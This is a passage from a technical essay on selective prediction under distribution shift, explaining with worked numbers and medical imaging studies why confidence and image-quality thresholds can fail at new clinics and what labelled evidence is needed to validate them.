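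The sum is only an upper bound, and the terms interact, so it can't be used to split an observed gap into exact shares. A wider gap after a shift also doesn't show that the ranking has got worse. In the two-clinic example from the opening section, the model made 100 errors per 1,000 inputs at the first clinic and 200 at the second, and in the better scenario the system refused 60% of the errors at both. A perfect ranking would have refused all of them. The gap at 80% coverage therefore doubles from 5 to 10 points. Yet the second clinic's refusals include fewer correct answers (80 instead of 140), and the signal separates errors from correct answers slightly better there. Reporting accuracy and error AUROC next to the gap lets readers see that accuracy fell and the ranking did not get worse.

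### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

All the measures so far need labels marking each answer as right or wrong. Many papers on novelty scores instead report how well the score separates familiar images from images in another dataset, usually also as an AUROC. This AUROC measures how well the score detects a new source, and it can be high even when the score finds few errors.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difference between detecting shifted inputs and detecting errors with brightened CIFAR-10 images. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. Given 1,000 originals and 1,000 images at the mildest level, a perfect detector of brightened images would refuse 804 correct answers along with 196 errors, and would let through all 63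 errors on the originals. A perfect detector of errors would refuse only the 259 wrong answers.

The researchers then simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 combinations of image dataset, type of shift and network. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector never refused a correct answer, but it missed the errors on familiar images, which made up more than 7% of all errors in most of these tests. When the shift came from blur, brightness, pixelation or changes designed to fool the network, it missed a larger share of the errors and also refused many correct answers. Comparisons between six real signals also gave different results depending on whether the test counted unfamiliar inputs or errors.

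Signals built to measure novelty can be weak at predicting errors on familiar inputs. Gogulapati compared five signals on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set. Top probability predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance to the average features of the predicted class. Combining top probability with entropy gave an AUROC of 0.924, but adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. The experiment used one network, one training run and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, so it doesn't show how well better novelty scores would do.

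Novelty scores can also fail to detect novel inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither unusual features nor uncertainty between known labels establishes that an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. Any label the network gives a dog is wrong, so this score would do badly in either test.

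A fairer test for deployment puts familiar, altered and unfamiliar inputs in one set. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) takes this approach from earlier work. The system should answer whenever the model is right, even on an altered image, and refuse whenever it is wrong, for whatever reason. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) show that separate tests can fail to settle which model a developer should choose. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a method that pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence was worse at ranking errors on familiar images. When they scored both abilities together and counted every answered digit as an error, the standard network did better.

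The joint measure uses two thresholds, one for novelty and one for confidence. Adding a novelty score helped clearly when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Even the clear gains may be overstated, because the measure uses the best pair of thresholds found in hindsight. The result also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, since novelty detection helps more on a test set full of digits than it would in a clinic with few unknown diseases.

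### What to report under shift

AURC, AUGRC and error AUROC depend only on the order of the signals, so they can miss failures caused by a shift in the signals' values. Suppose the ten inputs have signals of 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0.50, and the clinic has set its threshold at 0.62. The system answers seven inputs and gets one wrong. If a new camera lowers every signal by 0.2 without changing the answers, all three measures stay the same, but coverage drops to three inputs. If it instead raises every signal by 0.2, the measures still don't change, but the system answers all ten inputs and selective risk rises from about 14% to 30%.

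A test under shift therefore has to set the threshold on data from the old source and report the resulting coverage and selective risk on the new one. Reporting "risk at 80% coverage" on the new source is not enough, because finding the top 80% there amounts to choosing a new threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far tuned thresholds miss their target risks by averaging the absolute difference between target and observed risk over a range of targets. That average treats a system three points too cautious the same as one three points too risky, so a test should also report the direction of the miss.

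Results should also appear separately for each source. For example, a signal might give every photograph from clinic A a 0.9 and every photograph from clinic B a 0.6, while the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 inputs at A and 300 in 1,000 at B. The signal is useless within either clinic, with an error AUROC of 0.5. Pooling the clinics raises the AUROC to 0.72, because most errors come from B and most correct answers come from A. The pooled figure is relevant if one system with one threshold serves both clinics, but it doesn't show whether the signal can find errors within either clinic.

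Pooling can even reverse a comparison between methods. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that pooled and within-hospital results can rank methods differently, partly because pooling gives large hospitals more weight. It studies how often prediction sets contain the true answer, which differs from the coverage of an abstaining system. Pooling signals from separately tuned models can cause a similar problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for each of five train-test splits because each split rescales its confidence differently and the pooled value can differ appreciably from the average.

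Each estimate also needs a confidence interval. With 4 errors in 80 answers, selective risk is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 12%. With 40 errors in 800 answers, it runs from about 3.5% to 7%. Intervals for areas under curves have no simple formula, so researchers usually estimate them by recomputing the area on many bootstrap samples.

An interval can also show whether a threshold meets its target, which Gogulapati treats as separate from the error rate observed in the test. If the true selective risk were 5%, the chance of m answers without an error would be 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. So even a sample with no errors needs at least 59 answers to support a claim of less than 5% risk with 95% confidence. Gogulapati checked 315 combinations of signal, threshold and sample size and divided the 5% chance of a false claim among them, which raises the minimum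 to 171. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on feature distance could meet the 5% target. With 1,000 images, a threshold on entropy met it, and the model answered 84.8% of the test images with an observed risk of 2.05%, well below the target because the method is conservative.

These guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration images. An interval computed at one new hospital also applies only to that hospital. Adding photographs from there narrows the interval but does not measure how much risk varies between hospitals. Estimating that variation requires testing at several hospitals.

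## Why can a signal stop predicting errors on a new source?

A threshold tuned on one source can fail on another in three ways. The signal may stop giving errors the lowest scores, the same score may come with a higher error rate, or most inputs may fall below the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot's bound on the selective classification gap has a single term for shift, but the three failures need different fixes.

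Two quantities distinguish them. P(error | s) is the error rate among inputs with signal value s, and P(s) is the share of inputs with that value. For a threshold τ,

coverage = Σ P(s)

selective risk = Σ P(error | s) P(s) / Σ P(s),

where every sum runs over the values s ≥ τ. Consider a signal with only three values and a threshold of 0.5, so that the system refuses inputs at the lowest value. The table shows 1,000 inputs from the old source and from each of three invented new ones:

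| | Wrong at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.6 | Wrong at 0.3 | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old source | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80% | 5% |
| Ranking lost | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80% | 10% |
| More errors at each value | 20 of 500 (4%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80% | 10% |
| Most inputs refused | 2 of 100 (2%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 252 of 840 (30%) | 16% | 5% |

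On the first new source, the model makes 100 errors, as many as before, but its error rate is 10% at every signal value. Refusing the inputs with the lowest value now works no better than refusing inputs at random. Moving the threshold doesn't help, so the system needs a different signal.

A confidence signal can even rank wrong answers above correct ones. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested two language models that accept sound and images. Each model answered every question six times, and agreement among the answers was one confidence signal. On audio questions, greater agreement was associated with correct answers for MiniCPM-o 4.5 but with wrong answers for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Refusing answers with low agreement would therefore have tended to remove Gemini's better audio answers first. Each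 estimate rests on only 200 questions.

On the second new source, the order is intact, but each signal value has twice its old error rate, so selective risk doubles, as it did at the second clinic in the opening section. A similar rise can happen simply because errors become more common. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an error among answered inputs = odds of an error among all inputs × P(answered | error) / P(answered | correct),

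where an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). If the system still answers the same share of the right cases and the same share of the wrong ones, the fraction on the right doesn't change, and selective risk rises with the overall error rate.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found this pattern in software that locates cars in LiDAR scans, which are point clouds measured with laser pulses. Four networks draw boxes around the cars, and the system rejects a box when their average confidence is too low. Patel and Jung chose a threshold on scans from clear weather and used it unchanged in rain. The AUROC was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. The threshold also accepted nearly the same share of correct boxes in both conditions, and nearly the same share of wrong ones. But the share of all boxes that were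 wrong rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain. Among accepted boxes, it rose from 12% to about 17%, as Bayes' rule predicts. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so the rain itself may not have caused the extra errors.

The signal's values can also shift. Patel and Jung took a threshold on the disagreement between the networks' boxes from a detector for the nuScenes dataset and applied it to a separately trained detector for KITTI. Disagreement separated right from wrong boxes better on KITTI (AUROC 0.905, against 0.749), but its values were lower there, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes, against 8% on nuScenes. A new threshold can correct for this change of scale. It can't make up for weaker ranking or more frequent errors, because the system then has to refuse more correct boxes to meet the same limit on errors. Both problems appeared on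 KITTI between near and far cars, with the AUROC falling from 0.915 to 0.845 and the share of wrong boxes rising from 34% to 76%.

On the third new source, each signal value keeps its old error rate and selective risk is still 5%, but the system answers only 160 inputs, and 588 of its 840 refusals withhold a correct answer. As long as P(error | s) is stable and falls as s rises, a change in P(s) can never push selective risk above the error rate at the lowest accepted value, here 10%, but it can still make the system useless. When Patel and Jung moved the disagreement threshold in the opposite direction, from KITTI to nuScenes, the system accepted a box in almost no frame. It met a 1% error limit only because a frame without accepted boxes counted as free of errors. When the system rejects a correct box, the vehicle's planning software doesn't receive the detected car.

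These comparisons treat frames as independent, although consecutive frames show almost the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, the data no longer showed that any moved threshold had exceeded its limit.

### When quality stands in for the clinic

As the previous section showed, a signal that is useless within each clinic can look useful on pooled data. That signal had one value per clinic, but a quality score that varies within clinics can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 images from each of two clinics. Clinic A has a new camera and mostly routine patients. Clinic B has an old camera and sicker patients, whose disease is harder for the model to classify. Within each clinic, the model errs equally often on good and poor images:

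| | Good images | Poor images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 900 wrong (5%) | 5 of 100 wrong (5%) | 50 of 1,000 wrong (5%) |
| Clinic B | 25 of 100 wrong (25%) | 225 of 900 wrong (25%) | 250 of 1,000 wrong (25%) |
| Both | 70 of 1,000 wrong (7%) | 230 of 1,000 wrong (23%) | 300 of 2,000 wrong (15%) |

On the pooled data, refusing poor images seems to cut the error rate from 15% to 7%. Yet the error rate among answered images is still 5% at clinic A and 25% at clinic B, exactly as if the system had answered everything. The pooled rate falls because 900 of the 1,000 answered images now come from clinic A:

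P(error | good) = P(error | good, A) P(A | good) + P(error | good, B) P(B | good)

= 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.07.

For poor images the weights swap, which gives an error rate of 23%. Quality predicts errors here only because it imperfectly indicates which clinic an image came from. Refusing every image from clinic B would give an error rate of 5% at the same 50% coverage.

The rule does the most harm at clinic B, where it withholds 675 correct answers and leaves the other patients with a 25% error rate, while the developer expects 7%. If clinic B retook its photographs with a new camera and every image passed the check, the model would still be wrong on a quarter of them, because the errors come from the disease and not the photographs.

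The 7% also depends on the mix of clinics, so it can change even when nothing changes within either clinic. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this effect on multiple-choice questions. They set one threshold for all questions to keep errors under a limit, then changed the proportions of the question groups. Errors then exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

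*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* describes a similar mixture in repeated attempts at reasoning problems.

This 2026 paper reports that a confidence score called the logit gap had an AUROC of 0.80 over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, but only 0.58 when both attempts were at the same question. In 99% of the pairs, the attempts were at different questions, so the overall figure mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard questions. Such a score can help decide which questions to answer but is of little use for choosing between two attempts at the same question.

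### Inputs that defeat any fixed threshold

Any imperfect threshold will fail on some new source if nothing restricts how later inputs may differ from the validation data. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) prove this in *HalluPrism*, a paper on models that answer questions about images. Their proof covers systems that compare a single number, the signal, with a threshold τ that engineers fix on validation data. It also requires at least one possible input that has a signal above τ and gets a wrong answer, which practically every real system has.

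A new source can then consist entirely of such inputs. In the three-value example, 40 of the 800 answers on the old source were wrong. If all new inputs resembled those 40, the system would answer every one, and every answer would be wrong.

A signal can stop predicting errors on a new source even if its distribution stays the same. Suppose half of the new inputs resemble the ten errors at 0.9, 30% resemble the 30 errors at 0.6, and the remaining 20% have a signal of 0.3. Coverage is still 80% and the histogram of the signal is unchanged, but every answer is wrong. If only a tenth of the inputs came from this source and the rest from the old one, selective risk would rise from 5% to 14.5%. An opponent who can choose the inputs can search for such errors.

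The proof is short because it assumes that anything may change, in which case past error rates put no limit on future ones. The same construction also defeats a rule that uses ten signals, provided the rule accepts at least one wrong answer. HalluPrism adds three measurements to confidence, based on how the model responds to degraded images, a blank image and rephrased checks. Prakash and colleagues tried three formulas for combining these measurements with confidence, and all three ranked errors worse than confidence alone. For one model, Qwen3-VL, the best formula lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73.

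Prakash and colleagues don't reject thresholds. They conclude that a guarantee needs an assumption that links the validation data to later use, such as

P_new(error | s ≥ τ) = P_old(error | s ≥ τ).

The proof does not show how far real sources depart from this equation, and some shifts have little effect. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) applied a threshold tuned for 80% coverage to 200 test sets with moderately altered class frequencies. For a text classifier called Jev, average selective risk rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on one dataset and from 3.1% to 3.9% on another. For a second classifier, average selective risk changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. Coverage changed by at most 1.9 points for either classifier. These are averages over one kind of simulated shift, so results may have been worse on individual test sets, and a different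 shift, such as a new camera, could have a larger effect.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that label shift can reduce risk. The screening model in the opening section had a selective risk of 6.5% where 10% of patients had the disease, and this would fall to 5.3% where only 2% did.

The proof also doesn't apply to rules that developers build after the new inputs arrive. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that uses labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs. It guarantees a low error rate for any distribution of test inputs, as long as the correct answers follow a function from a simple enough class. But it limits refusals only for inputs from the training distribution, so the system might refuse almost everything from a new clinic.

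### What has to stay stable

If the equation above holds, selective risk stays at its old level, and coverage also stays the same if P(s ≥ τ) is unchanged. But the equation only restates the desired result. To expect it to hold, we need a reason why P(error | s) should be the same on both sources.

It may seem enough that the right answer to each input stays the same, as under covariate shift. For a fixed model, the chance e(x) of an error on a particular input x then doesn't change either. But many different inputs share a signal value, and

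P(error | s) = average of e(x) over the inputs with signal s.

This average can change when the mix of inputs with a given signal value changes, for instance when more of the good images come from clinic B. It stays the same under every such change only if all inputs with that value have the same chance of an error. Across a known set of clinics, it is enough for inputs with the same signal value to have the same average error rate at every clinic. The two-clinic example doesn't meet even this weaker condition, since good images have a 5% chance of an error at one clinic and 25% at the other.

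If developers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it. The method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) weights old inputs by how much more or less common they are at the new source. Suppose 20% of a new hospital's patients resemble those of clinic A and 80% resemble those of clinic B. Each group made up half of the pooled data, so clinic A's images get a weight of 0.4 and clinic B's get 1.6. The good images then count as 900 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.6 = 520 images, with 45 × 0.4 + 25 × 1.6 = 58 errors. Predicted selective risk rises from 7% to 11.2%, and predicted coverage falls from 50% to 26%.

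*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) states that estimates of this kind assume the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same at both sources. They also assume that the old data include the kinds of input that occur at the new source. If the hospital also treats patients unlike any at clinics A and B, no weighting of the old data can show the errors that occur on those patients.

Unlabelled images from the hospital can't confirm that the signal still relates to errors in the same way. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, without restrictions on the shift, unlabelled inputs show how the features have changed but can't validate a threshold, while a labelled sample from the new source can. A measure of drift can't replace those labels, and in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), adding a drift measure to a risk score made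 the score's ranking slightly worse.

More labels from the old source don't close the gap either. In a model analysed in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026), the information that old data contribute about the new source has the form

a² / (1/m + b²),

where m grows with the size of the old sample, a is the strength of the link between the sources, and b reflects how far the sources may differ. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the contribution is 50 at m = 100 and 99 at m = 10,000, and it never exceeds 100.

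Testing whether a signal still predicts errors therefore requires labelled inputs from each new source. Engineers can keep the old threshold and have experts label random samples of both the answered and the refused inputs. If the model is wrong no more often on the refused inputs than on the answered ones, the threshold no longer separates errors from correct answers. If it is wrong more often on the refused inputs, but its error rate on the answered ones is higher than at the old source, a stricter threshold may help. If both error rates match the old ones and coverage is low, the clinic needs better images or a better model, because a looser threshold would let in more errors.

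Suppose the experts label 100 answered and 100 refused images from one clinic and find 5 errors among the answered images and 20 among the refused ones. The difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 6 to 24 points, so the signal still predicts errors there. But with 5 errors in 100 answers, the sample can't show that the error rate on answered images is within a 5% limit.

Stricter error limits need far more labels. A 5% limit takes at least 59 answers without an error, and a 1% limit takes 299. Patel and Jung require 368 to test a moved threshold, because they allow a smaller chance of a false claim. The answers also have to be independent, so several photographs of one patient, or several frames from one recorded scene, can't count as separate cases. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 scenes, and just 24 of those show rain in daylight.

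## Does poor image quality predict a medical model's errors?

Google's retinal screening project in Thailand was an early field test of an image-quality check, which caused trouble for both nurses and patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a deep-learning system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* describes a conflict between the system's image-quality thresholds and the photographs that clinics with few resources could take.

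Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the system might call a photograph "ungradable" if a blur or dark area could hide anatomy it needed for a definite result. Lighting varied between clinics, and staff could become frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that a clinician might still consider readable. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients as fast as they could in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

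Under the original study protocol, every patient with ungradable images had to see an ophthalmologist. As a result, some patients travelled unnecessarily, missed a day of work and worried about a disease they might not have. The researchers therefore changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the images together with the patient's medical records.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, run from December 2018 to March 2020. Of these patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred. That total includes patients with disease or low visual acuity, so it doesn't show how many were referred only because of a poor photograph. The system found 91.4% of vision-threatening retinopathy cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. But a model can be good at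 diagnosis and still have a quality check that refuses the wrong images. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, calls the idea that deep learning judges gradability more objectively than busy health workers "implied but unproven".

### Three products and the same eyes

In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial products the same photographs of 500 eyes, taken in and around Chandigarh, India, in 2021. Human graders counted an eye as gradable if at least 80% of the image was visible and the blood vessels were clear up to their third branching.

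| | Eyes accepted | Eyes labelled as having retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.8% | 133 |
| AI 1 | 100% | 446 |
| AI 2 | 93.8% | 122 |
| AI 3 | 100% | 106 |

The products' refusals did not match the human grader's, although the acceptance rates look similar. AI 1 and AI 3 accepted all 16 eyes that the grader found ungradable. AI 2 refused about 31 eyes, at least 15 of which the grader could read. AI 1 accepted every eye, but this was of little use because it labelled almost nine in ten as diseased.

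Duggal and colleagues chose AI 3 for a community health centre in Punjab, after the company had trained it further. Human graders there found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the product refused only four of those 50. It accepted all 21 of the ungradable eyes from patients with a cataract, a clouding of the lens that also clouds the photograph.

The study reports that AI 3 detected retinopathy at the health centre with a sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it found) of 99.6% and a specificity (the share of healthy eyes it cleared) of 64.7%, and suggests that cataracts caused false alarms. But AI 3 labelled only 124 eyes as having retinopathy, while the graders found it in 189, so it must have missed at least 65, and the two percentages are probably swapped. Poor images may have contributed to the misses, but this study can't show whether they did, because the graders looked for retinopathy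 only in images they considered gradable.

### Error rates on poor images

To count errors on poor images, researchers need a diagnosis that doesn't depend on those images. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, obtained one by photographing patients twice. Staff at ten Danish general practices took the first photographs without dilating drops, and the program RetinaLyze analysed them. About six weeks later, an eye clinic dilated the patients' pupils and took new photographs, which two ophthalmologists graded.

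RetinaLyze can return a grey result for insufficient quality, but it never did so in this study. Two people experienced in judging retinal images rated 18.6% of the practices' photographs as ungradable. Krogh and colleagues calculated the program's accuracy with and without the poor images, and subtracting one set of counts from the other gives the results for the poor images alone:

| | Poor images | Other images |
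|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4 of 62 (6.5%) | 32 of 274 (11.7%) |
| Missed retinopathy | 2 of 4 | 3 of 15 |
| False alarms | 2 of 58 | 29 of 259 |

The program erred less often on the poor images. Refusing them would have raised selective risk from 10.7% to 11.7%, so in this sample, refusing images by human quality rating would have been worse than refusing them at random.

How RetinaLyze works may explain this. It counts red spots in the retina and reports retinopathy if it finds any. Blur can hide both these spots and marks that the program would mistake for them, and when the program finds no spots, it reports no retinopathy. That answer was right for 317 of the 336 images. A poor photograph can therefore lower the error rate while making a missed disease more likely, which is the worse error in screening. The study is too small to establish either effect, since only four of the poor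 images came from eyes with retinopathy. The quality ratings were also uncertain. The two raters agreed on 89.2% of images, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

Poor image quality predicted errors better in a glaucoma study. Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, tested a product called retinIA on 435 patients at an eye hospital in Mexico City. The software measures the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc can be a sign of glaucoma. The software checks image quality around the disc before measuring the cup.

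With the check on, the product gave a measurement for 61.6% of patients. Three ophthalmologists could measure 78.6% from the same photographs, so the check was stricter than the experts. With the check off, the product's coverage rose to 96.8%. The researchers then compared its answers with the experts' measurements, separating patients whose images had passed the check from those whose images had failed:

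| With the check off | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images had passed | 86.5% | 67.4% | 91.0% |
| Images had failed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 80.3% |

The error rate was 23.3% among patients the check would have refused and 13.5% among the others, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. All the photographs came from one hospital and one model of camera, so the confounding between clinics described in the previous section can't explain the difference. The comparison excludes the one-fifth of patients whose images the experts couldn't measure either. On those images, the product's measurements agreed less well with the findings of residents who had examined the patients in person, which suggests larger errors.

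The extra errors were almost all false alarms, so whether the check is worth having depends on what happens to the patients it refuses. At the published rates, the experts would class about 27 of every 100 refused patients as glaucoma suspects. Without the check, the product would flag 18 of those 27, miss 9, and raise 14 false alarms. If the clinic instead referred all 100 to a specialist, it would miss no suspects but refer 73 people unnecessarily. A clinic with few specialists might prefer to go without the check and accept less accurate answers.

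### When few images are poor

A quality check can only reduce the overall error rate by much if poor images are common. Baum, Bonmati and colleagues (2020), in *Image quality assessment for closed-loop computer-assisted lung ultrasound*, built a check for a classifier that looks for signs of COVID-19 in ultrasound images. The classifier was right on 95% of images overall and on 86% of those with insufficient quality. But an experienced researcher had labelled only 699 of the 28,122 images from the test hospital, or 2.5%, as insufficient. Removing exactly those images would give an accuracy of about

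(95.0 − 0.025 × 86) / 0.975 = 95.2%,

a gain of only 0.2 percentage points.

Baum and colleagues trained three versions of the check at one hospital and tested them at another that used the same type of probe. The first version was trained on images labelled as sufficient or insufficient. The second was a novelty detector trained only on sufficient images, and the third averaged the other two. On the images each version accepted, the classifier's accuracy was 95.0%, 96.5% and 95.2%, respectively.

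The averaged version caught 99.5% of the insufficient images at the new hospital but also refused 14.2% of the sufficient ones. Sufficient images were so much more common that they made up about 85% of everything it refused. The novelty detector caught fewer of the insufficient images (88.9%) but raised the classifier's accuracy the most, to 96.5%. Removing insufficient images alone can't account for that rise, so this version must also have refused some images that looked acceptable to the human rater but that the classifier got wrong. This fits the distinction between perceived and task-based quality, but the evidence is thin. The test images came from 22 patients, at ten frames per second, so many were nearly identical, and experienced clinicians had done the scanning.

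Wundram, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control*, found a similar partial link between image quality and errors in software that traces the blood vessels in retinal photographs. They counted an image as low quality if it was blurred, had low contrast, or had bad lighting or colour. Most of the badly traced images were of low quality, but some low-quality images had high Dice scores. The paper plots these images individually without counting them, so it doesn't give the share of refusals based on image quality that would have been unnecessary. A novelty score would probably not have helped, because the training data contained similar low-quality images.

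Wundram and colleagues instead estimate the Dice score from the model's output. The software produces several plausible tracings of an image, estimates a Dice score for each from the model's pixel probabilities, and measures how much the estimates vary. If ŷ is the estimated score and σ the standard deviation of the estimates, the predicted range is

ŷ − qσ to ŷ + qσ.

The factor q is chosen so that the range contains the true Dice score for about 90% of a set of calibration images that people have traced by hand. If ŷ is 0.85, σ is 0.02 and q is 3, the range is 0.79 to 0.91, and a clinic that requires a score of at least 0.8 would have a person check the tracing. A blurred image with a range of 0.86 to 0.92 would pass without a retake.

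The best of the five methods tested gave estimates that were off by 0.027 on average. The estimates were less accurate on low-quality images, where the ranges were also typically wider. The 90% guarantee may not hold for a new camera.

### Diseases that spoil the photograph

The disease that needs diagnosing can itself make an image poor. In the Mexico City study, the residents found a detached retina in 10.0% of the patients whose photographs the experts couldn't measure, compared with 1.2% of the others. Vitreous haemorrhage (bleeding into the gel that fills the eye) was also more common, at 7.5% against 1.5%. The difference for cataracts was smaller, at 9.2% against 7.2%.

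Leaving such patients out can make a model look safer than it is. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues also tested retinIA on retinal disease in general, using a separate quality check that refused 9.2% of patients. In the remaining patients, it found every case with a high risk of vision loss, a category that includes haemorrhage and detachment. But this 100% sensitivity excludes the refused patients, and the residents had diagnosed haemorrhage or detachment in 15.4% of them, or about six people.

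Refused patients are not always sicker. In the Danish study, 4 of the 62 poor images (6.5%) came from eyes with retinopathy, close to the 5.5% among the other images. That study excluded patients over 70, partly because other eye conditions make older people harder to photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, patients with and without a usable result also had similar rates of retinopathy. The refused group depends on who comes to the clinic, so a developer can't assume that refused patients at one site will have disease as often as those at another.

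One response is to treat a failed photograph as a possible symptom. If a patient is at least 60, has blurry vision and has no usable images, retinIA reports a possible clouding of the eye. Its rules also use other symptoms, such as sensitivity to light. They flagged only 14 of the 40 patients whom the residents diagnosed with a cataract, along with 35 without that diagnosis. Some cataracts still allow a clear enough photograph, and some of those 35 patients may have had a different kind of clouding.

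Another approach is to classify the cause of poor quality. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of image quality on color fundus retinal images*, trained software to separate images spoiled by an eye abnormality from those spoiled by an artefact, such as blur or underexposure. Retaking the photograph can fix an artefact but not an abnormality such as a cataract. They counted blocked retinal veins, the disease in the earlier example of a sharp photograph, among the abnormalities because severe cases can obscure the image.

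On 356 images from a Shanghai hospital, the software separated good from poor images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. It did less well at identifying the cause of poor quality. Of 104 images spoiled by an eye abnormality, it classified 91 correctly and attributed the other 13 to artefacts. Seven of the 13 showed a blocked vein and six showed clouding of the vitreous gel. If staff had relied on the software, these patients would have been photographed again instead of referred. The software also attributed 4 of the 54 images with artefacts to an eye abnormality.

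The near-perfect figure may not hold in ordinary clinics. The researchers assembled the images to represent particular conditions, and some of the training images came from the same hospital. The Indian and Danish products, which worked on photographs of consecutive or invited patients, accepted most or all of the poor images.

### Choosing among several photographs

Patients with skin conditions often send a remote dermatologist several photographs, and a model may classify one correctly and another wrongly. In *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) asked how much accuracy would improve if software could pick the photograph that the model is most likely to classify correctly.

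The researchers used six public datasets. Two contain photographs of different body sites from the same patient, two show the same lesion from several viewpoints or with different imaging methods, and two contain repeated images of the same lesion. Nine existing networks, or "backbones", turned each image into a list of features without being retrained. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the features from one type of image in 60% of the cases, then applied it to every image of the remaining cases. They repeated this with ten random splits.

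The measure was weighted F1. For each diagnosis, F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and the weighted version averages the results according to how common each diagnosis is. The table shows the average gain over picking a photograph at random:

| How the software uses a case's photographs | Gain in F1 (points) |
|---|---|
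| Picks a correctly classified one whenever there is one | 19.6 |
| Picks by confidence plus Mahalanobis distance | 4.4 |
| Averages the predicted probabilities of all photographs | 4.4 |
| Picks by confidence | 3.7 |
| Picks by stability when the features change slightly | 2.5 |
| Picks by Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 |
| Takes a majority vote | 1.6 |
| Picks the one most similar to the others | 0.8 |
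| Picks by the length of the feature vector | 0.3 |

Confidence captured about a fifth of the possible gain. It helped most on PASSION, a set of patients' photographs from sub-Saharan Africa, where it added 5.2 points, and least on SCIN, where it added 1.6. Combining confidence with Mahalanobis distance requires a set of labelled images, and on average the combination did no better than taking the mean of the predictions for all of a case's photographs.

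The choice of photograph only matters in "mixed" cases, where the model gets some photographs right and others wrong. If the software always picks one photograph, then

accuracy = share of cases with every photograph right + share of mixed cases × hit rate,

where the hit rate is how often the software picks a correctly classified photograph in a mixed case. Suppose the model gets every photograph right in 30% of cases and every one wrong in another 30%, and the remaining 40% are mixed. A hit rate of 50% gives an accuracy of 50%. Raising the hit rate to 60% adds only 4 percentage points, while a perfect selector would add 20.

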